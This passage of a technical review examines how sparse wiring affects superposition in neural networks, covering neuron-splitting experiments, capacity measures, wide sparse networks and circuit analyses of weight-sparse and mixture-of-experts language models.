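Consider two layers with 256 weights each, one with eight neurons that read all 32 inputs and one with 16 neurons that read 16 of the 32. Counting every neuron at which a pair of inputs meets, the first layer has 3,968 meetings and the second 1,920, so about half the opportunities for interference disappear. But meetings of four inputs fall much further, from 287,680 to 29,120, which matters if the layer has to compute ANDs of four inputs. (This is plain counting, as are the other figures in this section that we mark as our own.)

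### Splitting a trained neuron

Kong and colleagues (ICML 2026) call their procedure fixed parameter expansion. They first train a small dense network, then replace each hidden neuron with α copies, called sub-neurons, and divide the neuron's inputs among them. Each input goes to exactly one sub-neuron and keeps its trained weight. With α = 2, a neuron with 32 inputs becomes two sub-neurons with 16 inputs each.

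Every sub-neuron also gets a copy of the original neuron's outgoing weights, which raises the total number of weights. To restore the original total, Kong and colleagues delete the smallest weights in both layers. In a classifier with 512 inputs, eight neurons and 100 outputs, splitting each neuron in two adds 800 outgoing weights, so 800 of the resulting 5,696 must be deleted. Training then continues with the missing connections fixed at zero.

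The split changes what the network computes, even before any deletion. Suppose a neuron receives 2 from one half of its inputs and −1 from the other. It outputs ReLU(2 − 1) = 1, but the outputs of the two sub-neurons add up to ReLU(2) + ReLU(−1) = 2. Inputs in different halves can no longer cancel before the ReLU, and further training has to make up for that.

### Eight clauses on eight neurons

The main test, like Adler and colleagues' search for feature channels, asks a network whether a Boolean formula such as this one is true:

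(*x*₁ AND *x*₂ AND *x*₃ AND *x*₄) OR (*x*₅ AND *x*₆ AND *x*₇ AND *x*₈) OR …

Each bracket is a clause, and no two clauses share an input. In Kong and colleagues' data, half the examples satisfy the formula, and many of the others fail it by a single input.

Their example has eight clauses and eight neurons. The dense network reached 78.7 per cent test accuracy, and its weights showed a clear pattern for only four of the clauses. Splitting each neuron in two at random raised the accuracy to 88.7 per cent. Using a clause-aligned split instead, which keeps the four inputs of a clause together, raised it to 99.4 per cent, with clear patterns for all eight clauses.

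### Fewer collisions, but fewer whole clauses

Kong and colleagues explain the gain from random splitting by counting collisions. A neuron covers a clause if it receives all of the clause's inputs, and a collision occurs when a neuron covers two clauses. They argue that such a neuron gets conflicting updates during training, which makes it hard to learn either clause well.

Suppose each clause has *k* inputs and each sub-neuron reads a random 1/α of all inputs. A sub-neuron then covers a given clause with probability of about α^(−*k*), and two given clauses with probability of about α^(−2*k*). There are α times as many neurons as before, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of about α^(2*k*−1). This factor is 128 if each sub-neuron reads half the inputs and each clause has four. With only 32 inputs, the exact reduction is even larger. The dense layer has 224 collisions (28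 pairs of clauses at each of eight neurons), while the layer whose sub-neurons each read a random half of the inputs has about 0.5 on average.

Coverage falls too, though. In a dense layer of *n* neurons, all *n* cover every clause. After a random split, only about *n*/α^(*k*−1) do, which in the example is one instead of eight. The chance that no sub-neuron covers a particular clause is about *e* to the power −*n*/α^(*k*−1). For *C* clauses, Kong and colleagues conclude that the layer covers all of them with probability at least 1 − ε if

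*n* > α^(*k*−1) · ln(*C*/ε)

For α = 2, eight clauses and ε = 0.1, this requires about 35 neurons before splitting, but the example has only eight neurons. A dense layer with 35 neurons could give each clause several neurons of its own, so it wouldn't need superposition. By our arithmetic, the guarantee can hold in a layer with more clauses than neurons only if there are at least about 50 clauses, and the Boolean experiments used at most 32.

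When a neuron's inputs are randomly halved in the example, a clause has a probability of about 0.10 of staying whole, with all four of its inputs in the same half. Over eight neurons, an average of 4.6 of the eight clauses stay whole at least once. A network that recognised only those clauses would score about 79 per cent, because it would still be right about the half of the examples that satisfy no clause. The dense network also scored about 79 per cent, but this is a coincidence. The randomly split network did better, so it probably also used some of the broken clauses. Its output can add up evidence from several neurons, such as one that reads three of a clause's inputs and another that reads the fourth.

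Collisions can't explain why the clause-aligned split did best. If that split gives each sub-neuron four of the eight clauses, it has 96 collisions, nearly 200 times as many as the random split. It does preserve coverage, because every clause stays whole on eight sub-neurons. The collision count also excludes clauses that are only partly present on a sub-neuron. A random half of the inputs contains at least one input from 7.6 of the eight clauses on average, so a randomly split sub-neuron still mixes nearly all of them.

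Kong and colleagues conclude that reduced collisions, rather than precise assignment, are a main cause of the improvement. In this example, however, splitting at random gained 10 percentage points, and keeping clauses together gained another 10.7. The clause-aligned split also consistently did better in their larger set of Boolean experiments, which varied the numbers of neurons and clauses. With eight neurons, the gains from splitting grew up to about 16 clauses and then levelled off or shrank. With eight clauses, the gains shrank as the dense network got more neurons.

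### Measuring interference as capacity

To test whether splitting reduces interference, Kong and colleagues use a measure that Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, defined for features in a shared layer. The capacity of feature *i* is

*C*ᵢ = (*w*ᵢ · *w*ᵢ)² / Σⱼ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ)²

where the sum includes *j* = *i*. A feature whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has capacity 1. Overlaps enlarge the denominator and lower the capacity, and a feature with no direction counts as 0. For three features at 120 degrees in two dimensions, each has capacity 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two thirds.

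Scherlis and colleagues proved that the capacities can't add up to more than the number of neurons. The total reaches this limit of 2 both when the three features are at 120 degrees and when two are perpendicular and the layer doesn't represent the third. Total capacity therefore shows how much of the layer's space the features use, and dividing it by the number of features shows how much they interfere. Neither capacity nor the overlaps used to calculate it show how many connections a neuron has.

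With eight clauses (32 inputs), Kong and colleagues report a total capacity of 3.9 in the dense network, 7.0 after the clause-aligned split and 6.8 after the random split. The number of clauses limits all three totals to 8. The dense network had enough neurons to give every clause a perpendicular direction, but it used only about half of that capacity. With 32 clauses, the dense total was 7.7, close to its limit of 8, so only extra neurons could raise it much further. The clause-aligned total was 16.9. Networks with 16 neurons can't average more than 16, so the split networks in this comparison must have had 32.

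We calculated the expected total for randomly drawn directions, with no training or sparse wiring, to see how much of the rise could come from width alone.

| Clauses | Dense, 8 neurons | Random directions, 8 neurons | Clause-aligned split | Random split | Random directions, 32 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3.9 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| 15 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| 25 | 6.2 | 6.5 | 14.2 | 15.0 | 14.5 |
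| 32 | 7.7 | 6.8 | 16.9 | 13.8 | 16.5 |

The agreement is close, so the added neurons account for nearly all of the measured rise. Sparse wiring still helps, because it gives the split networks about the same capacity as a dense layer with 32 neurons while using a quarter of the incoming weights. This fits the earlier calculation for shared circuits, in which the average squared overlap depended on the number of neurons and not on how many of them each feature reached.

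The second measure is the average cosine similarity between the weight vectors of different neurons. For eight clauses, it was 0.29 in the dense network, 0.15 after the clause-aligned split and 0.17 after the random one. This is weaker evidence, because splitting automatically lowers the similarity. Two sub-neurons from the same parent share no inputs, so their similarity is zero. For sub-neurons from different parents, a random split divides the similarity by about α on average, before any further training.

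Kong and colleagues also found that accuracy improved most in the networks where capacity rose most. But they got this correlation by varying the number of neurons, and small networks have more room to improve in both accuracy and capacity. The correlation would look much the same if the extra neurons improved accuracy in some way other than by raising capacity.

### Image classifiers

The image experiments mostly use CLIP, a model from OpenAI that converts each picture into a list of 512 numbers. A small network with one hidden layer then assigns the picture to a class. For CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the table gives test accuracies in per cent. In the last column, the sub-neurons read as many inputs as in the ordinary split, but Kong and colleagues chose each sub-neuron's inputs independently, so that they can overlap. (They ran this comparison separately, and the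 repeated disjoint splits scored within 0.4 points of those shown.)

| Neurons before splitting | Dense | Random split, disjoint inputs | Random split, overlapping inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
| 8 | 57.8 | 65.9 | 64.8 |
| 16 | 69.7 | 72.8 | 71.8 |
| 32 | 76.4 | 77.1 | 76.0 |
| 64 | 78.6 | 78.8 | 78.1 |
| 128 | 79.2 | 79.3 | 79.1 |

The gain from splitting shrinks from 18.6 points with four neurons to 0.1 with 128. Kong and colleagues expected this, since features don't have to share neurons as much in a wider network. They also found that the gain grew with the number of classes. With ten neurons, a random split added 0.8 points for 40 classes and 5.9 points for 100.

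These results also have a simpler explanation that doesn't involve interference between inputs. A network with eight hidden neurons has to produce all 100 class scores from eight numbers, and splitting the neurons gives it at least 16. The extra neurons help less once there are about as many neurons as classes. The experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict large gains in narrow networks and small gains in wide ones.

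Comparing the overlapping split with the disjoint split shows how much of the gain requires disjoint inputs. With four neurons, none of the gain requires them. With eight, the overlapping split gains 7.0 points over the dense network and the disjoint split gains about 8. At these sizes, most of the improvement comes from having more neurons. From 32 neurons upwards, the overlapping split does slightly worse than the dense network, while the disjoint split still does slightly better. Kong and colleagues take this as evidence that disjoint inputs help by reducing collisions.

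But their own derivation allows each sub-neuron's inputs to be chosen independently, so it predicts the same drop in collisions for the overlapping split. How many trained incoming weights each split keeps may matter more. The disjoint split starts with nearly all of them. With overlapping halves, about a quarter of a neuron's inputs go to neither sub-neuron, and another quarter go to both. A wide network that has already learned the task well has more to lose, and it gets only 25 more passes through the data to recover.

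Kong and colleagues also tried DropConnect, an older method that deletes a different random set of connections at every training step and uses all of them at test time. Networks trained this way did worse than the dense network at every width, so the benefit of splitting doesn't come simply from training with random deletions.

On images, nobody knows which inputs form a feature. As a substitute for clauses, Kong and colleagues grouped inputs whose weights overlapped in similar ways and kept each group together. With CLIP inputs, this did no better than random splitting. They suspect the method didn't find the true features. Splitting worked better early in training than late, perhaps because a dense network that has trained for longer is harder to reorganise.

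The largest relative gains are the least informative. In one experiment, the network learned to process the pictures itself instead of using CLIP. With eight neurons, the randomly split version scored 14.9 per cent and the dense version scored 1 per cent, which is no better than guessing among 100 classes and so a poor baseline. With 128 neurons, the dense version scored 59.7 per cent and the split version 59.9. A five-layer classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much larger set of pictures, improved by about a percentage point in its narrower versions and by 0.1 points, from 46.9 to 47.0, in the widest.

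### Training wide, sparse networks from the start

Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020) had already widened networks without adding weights in *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* They chose at random which connections to leave out before training and never changed that choice, so they had no trained weights to preserve.

They trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on ImageNet. Doubling the width of the dense network raised its accuracy from 68.0 to 70.2 per cent and its number of weights from 11.7 to 45.7 million. A sparse network of the doubled width, with only 11.7 million weights, reached 70.0 per cent, so nearly all the improvement came from width. At four times the original width, the sparse network scored 70.5 per cent and the dense one 71.9. The sparse networks' test accuracy stopped improving at about the width where they began to fit their training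 data less well.

These networks also had overlapping random inputs, and they improved at sizes far beyond where Kong and colleagues' overlapping split stopped helping. This supports the idea that losing trained weights hurt that split, although the two sets of experiments differ in many other ways.

A smaller experiment used 3,970 weights to classify handwritten digits. With five hidden neurons, the network was right about 90 per cent of the time. The best sparse networks, with 80 or 160 neurons, reached 96.3 per cent. We estimate that at a width of 80, each neuron was connected to about 40 of the 784 pixels.

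Golubeva and colleagues repeated this without the nonlinear function, and widening still raised accuracy, from about 90 to 92.7 per cent. A linear network can't compute ANDs, so its improvement can't come from better computation in superposition. But five hidden neurons restrict the scores for the ten digits to five dimensions, and a wider layer removes that restriction. The simpler account of the image results seems right, at least in this case.

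Golubeva and colleagues propose another explanation. A very wide dense network behaves in some respects like a fixed rule for comparing inputs, called a kernel. They suggest that a sparse network does best when its own kernel, before training, is as close as possible to that of an infinitely wide dense network. For a network with *d* inputs, *n* hidden neurons and a fraction γ of its weights present, the expected squared distance between the two is approximately

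(1/4*d*) · [¼(1/√γ − 1)² + (*d*/*n*)(1 − 1/π²)]

The first term grows as the wiring gets sparser, and the second shrinks as the layer gets wider. With the number of weights fixed, the best γ is about √(*n*₀/(4*d*)), where *n*₀ is the width of a dense network with that many weights. For *d* = 784 pixels and *n*₀ = 8, this gives γ ≈ 0.05, or about 160 neurons that read 40 pixels each. In tests on digits, the distance was smallest at about the width where accuracy was highest.

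This explanation doesn't involve features, yet it also predicts that widening helps up to a point and then hurts. The coverage argument predicts a limit that depends on the task. If the network has to combine *k* inputs at a time, the number of neurons that cover each combination falls as α^(*k*−1), so a task with larger clauses should stop benefiting from random splits sooner. The kernel formula doesn't contain *k*, so training the same network on clauses of two, four and six inputs could help distinguish the two explanations, but neither group reports such a comparison.

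Others have since applied the idea to larger networks. *Sparse-IFT* (2023) replaces dense layers with wider sparse ones that need the same amount of arithmetic, and Gao and colleagues widen their weight-sparse transformers. In reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error, *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the advantage of sparse networks over dense ones grew with model size on four difficult simulated control tasks, especially above 100 million parameters. This is the opposite of the trend in the image classifiers. The shrinking gains on CIFAR-100 may therefore be due more to the task than to network size, since a dense layer of 64 neurons already does almost as well on it as one of 128.

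## Do weight-sparse language models behave as the toy models predict?

Nobody knows a language model's features in advance, so the counting bounds can't be checked on it directly. But the toy models suggest that removing connections while keeping the number of neurons fixed should make the model worse at predicting text and leave fewer features on each neuron. Spreading the same number of weights over more neurons should improve prediction and also reduce the number of features per neuron. Some features should still share neurons, because small, overlapping groups of neurons can hold more features than separate neurons can.

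### How OpenAI trained its models

Most of the evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained transformer language models on Python code. Most of the models had eight layers and 2,048 channels. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Over the first half of training, they lowered the share of weights kept, down to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

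This procedure limits the average fan-in but doesn't cap it for any single neuron. If 1 weight in 100 is nonzero, a neuron in a model with 2,048 channels receives input from about 20 of them on average. Gao and colleagues set a minimum, usually leaving each neuron at least four nonzero weights so that fewer neurons would stop responding altogether. This made the models slightly worse at predicting code, and Gao and colleagues suspect the minimum keeps some useless neurons active.

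### Smaller circuits at a cost

To measure how tangled a model is, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple two-answer tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that still solves it when every other component is frozen at its average activation. They measured this circuit's size by counting the nonzero weights connecting its components. A sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted Python code equally well.

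The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quote. A second neuron is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, and an attention head, which moves information between tokens, copies that neuron's value to the end of the string. The second neuron's signal could be a single feature with two values, but it also looks like one of the toy models' antipodal pairs.

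Both predictions about size held. At a fixed width, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but predicted text less well. At a fixed number of nonzero weights, wider models had smaller circuits and predicted text better. Gao and colleagues point out that a wider model has more possible positions for each weight. Counting these positions also raised the upper limit for sparse layers in the description-length argument. Doubling the width makes each matrix four times as large, so each nonzero weight's position carries about two more bits of information. But as with the image classifiers, the extra neurons may help for reasons unrelated to interference.

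The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still listed this as a challenge in November 2026.

### Concepts that stay spread out

In the circuits for harder tasks, Gao and colleagues still often found a concept spread over several components that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. They offer two possible explanations. A small amount of superposition over groups of a few components may be the better solution, as it was for the toy networks where each feature had five to seven neurons. Or the models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels, whereas large sparse autoencoders have millions of directions. If width is the problem, the spreading should disappear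 as models get wider at a fixed number of weights, whereas some should remain if superposition is the better solution.

The number of connections varies a lot between circuits. The four main components of the circuit that closes strings have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the nine it uses. A circuit that counts how deeply lists are nested uses six channels with 283 connections. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace it without examples of the task.

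They simplified the nesting circuit by removing a component that seemed redundant and scaling up another to compensate. They warn that such rescaling can hide superposition if used freely. In this case, replacing the first component's output with a multiple of the second's damaged the model's predictions about a sixth as much as deleting the first component did, so that component was probably mostly redundant.

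Circuit size and another measure of simplicity gave opposite results. Gao and colleagues replaced every activation in a circuit with one of two values and checked whether the circuit still worked. At a fixed width, this generally worked better in models with more nonzero weights, possibly because a component with few connections carries more information in the size of its activation. In the nesting circuit, for example, one component has different values outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

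### What circuit size leaves out

Circuit size depends on how many neurons each feature uses, whereas superposition depends on how many features share the available dimensions. Suppose a layer of 64 neurons stores 64 features in four groups of 16, and each feature is spread evenly over its group's 16 neurons in a direction perpendicular to the others. There is no interference, but reading a feature takes 16 connections. A second layer of 64 neurons stores 128 features as antipodal pairs, so reading a feature takes one connection. The second layer's circuits are 16 times smaller, yet it is the only one of the two with superposition. (This is our own example.)

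By the edge count, using fewer neurons per feature puts fewer features on each neuron if the numbers of features and neurons stay the same, but those numbers may change. A model that predicts text less well after some of its weights are removed has probably lost some features. Comparing models with equal loss only partly solves this problem, because they may represent different features, and the sparse model probably needs more neurons to reach the same loss.

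The noise calculations suggested that a tight cap on each neuron's connections hurts rare features most. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found the opposite after removing weights from trained language models. Rare features, as identified by sparse autoencoders, survived much better than frequent ones. But those models had learned their features with dense connections, so the result may not apply to models trained with few connections.

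Searching for a small circuit can also hide interference. Freezing everything outside the circuit stops most other features from varying, so they can't disturb the neurons they share with the circuit. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiments on simple English stories and found further problems with the method. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only some sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller.

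Drori then made up a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search still found a circuit that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. It had about 30 components, compared with about ten in the circuit for choosing the correct pronoun. Some components also played different roles in the small circuit than in the full model. For example, one detected questions only in the small circuit.

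Part of the problem is that the model rescales its activations before the final output. A small circuit produces weaker activations, and the rescaling amplifies them. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. Drori had also frozen components outside the circuit at zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Freezing them at zero gave smaller circuits, but perhaps less faithful ones. These results cast doubt on the search method and leave open whether weight-sparse training reduces sharing.

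Comparisons between circuits are also sensitive to method. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse transformers on short logic proofs. Circuits from a dense model and one with 75 per cent of its weights at zero seemed to use many of the same attention heads, but the overlap fell sharply when they broke ties between equally scored heads at random. A neuron in that sparse model still takes input from about 500 channels on average, so the experiment doesn't test a tight limit on connections.

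### A dense layer that imitates a sparse one

Weight sparsity may not be the main reason why the neurons in OpenAI's models look cleaner, because Gao and colleagues also limited how many activations could be nonzero. They found that a mild limit helped, but a much stricter one worsened the trade-off between capability and circuit size. *Sparse Transformer* tests activation sparsity without weight sparsity. Its main model is a five-layer transformer trained on children's stories. In each layer, only the eight most active of the 8,192 neurons pass on a signal for each token, but every neuron still connects to all 256 channels.

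For each of 100 neurons, the researchers had a language model describe what activates the neuron, then use that description to guess which of 20 new examples activate it. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Neurons per layer | Neurons allowed to be active | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | All | 0.565 |
| 1,024 | All | 0.605 |
| 8,192 | All | 0.667 |
| 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

Adding neurons alone helped only a little, and the difference between 1,024 and 8,192 neurons is within the margin of error. Limiting how many could be active helped much more. So neurons can be easy to describe even when each connects to every channel. However, the score doesn't measure how many features a neuron represents. A neuron can score badly because it represents several unrelated features or one that is hard to put into words.

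To study superposition, the researchers then trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the output of one of the sparse layers, which it did with a normalised squared error of 0.078. For each sparse neuron, they averaged the activations of the dense neurons over all the inputs on which it was active. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 per cent of each sparse neuron's total, and about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 per cent of each dense neuron's total. One dense neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time.

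If each of 8,192 features uses 20 of 1,024 neurons, each neuron is used by an average of 160 features, so the two numbers are not independent. The 20 is probably too high, because eight sparse neurons are active at a time and the average for one includes the dense layer's response to the other seven. The weights are better evidence. Each dense neuron's weights resembled a weighted average of its sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 after shuffling.

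The researchers also found that sparse neurons that were often active together tended to map to the same dense neurons. This is surprising, since features that are often active together interfere most. But the measure would probably show this overlap even if the features used different dense neurons, because the two averages come from many of the same inputs.

The experiment shows that a dense layer can mix many features that were separate in a sparse one. The dense layer has an eighth as many neurons and no limit on how many can be active, and the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributes to the mixing. It also leaves the fan-in unchanged. Training several 1,024-neuron layers with different fan-in caps to imitate the same sparse layer would test the toy models more directly, because the features would be known in advance.

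### Testing one weight at a time

No published study seems to have counted the features on each neuron of a weight-sparse language model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) come closest in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, which tests whether a single weight has a single recognisable use. They delete the weight, find where the model's predictions change, and have a language model write a short rule describing those places. The rule is good if restoring the weight only where the rule applies undoes at least three quarters of the damage, while restoring it everywhere else undoes at most a quarter. The rule must also hold on ten new samples of text.

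| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, same architecture | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's two models is the most useful because they have the same number of neurons. It supports the prediction that fewer connections mean less sharing. If each channel carries few features, as the theorems require, we would also expect a weight to have one simple use. Most weights failed the test for this, though about a quarter of those with the largest effects in the sparse models passed. The test can miss real uses because its rules describe only nearby tokens and can't express a property such as "refers to a person".

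A neuron can also combine several kinds of input into one fairly clear signal. In Drori's sparse model, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied a neuron with 86 inputs that responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered". Of the 20 strongest inputs, six responded to speech verbs. Three responded to words such as "thought" and "believed", which made the neuron less active, and the others responded mostly to punctuation or particular words. The remaining 66 inputs had effects too small to measure. Even in a sparse model, fan-in can be much larger than the number of inputs with a measurable effect.

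### Using only some weights on each input

Gao and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models could also limit sharing. In these models, a router skips some blocks of neurons (experts) for each token. Weights in the skipped experts can't add noise, so such a model might have more nonzero weights without starting to compute in superposition.

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested a related idea in the toy autoencoder by compressing 100 features into 20 hidden units, arranged either as one dense layer or split among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense layer stored the most features per dimension, and this ratio fell towards one as they added experts. The dense layer also reconstructed its input more accurately, so the experts may have reduced superposition partly by storing fewer features. However, the gap in accuracy narrowed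 with more experts, so the loss in accuracy may be small.

Full-size language models provide similar evidence. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested how well a few neurons could identify each of 58 properties of text, such as parts of speech. A single neuron often did almost as well as 64 in mixture-of-experts models, but not in dense ones. The advantage over dense models was larger in models that used a smaller share of their experts at a time.

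This comparison probably favours the experts. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens the router sent to it, then reported the best expert for each property. If 90 per cent of an expert's tokens have the property, always answering "yes" scores 0.95 on their measure, where 1 is perfect. Neither study limited the connections inside the experts, so it remains untested whether routing would let a weight-sparse model keep more weights without more sharing.
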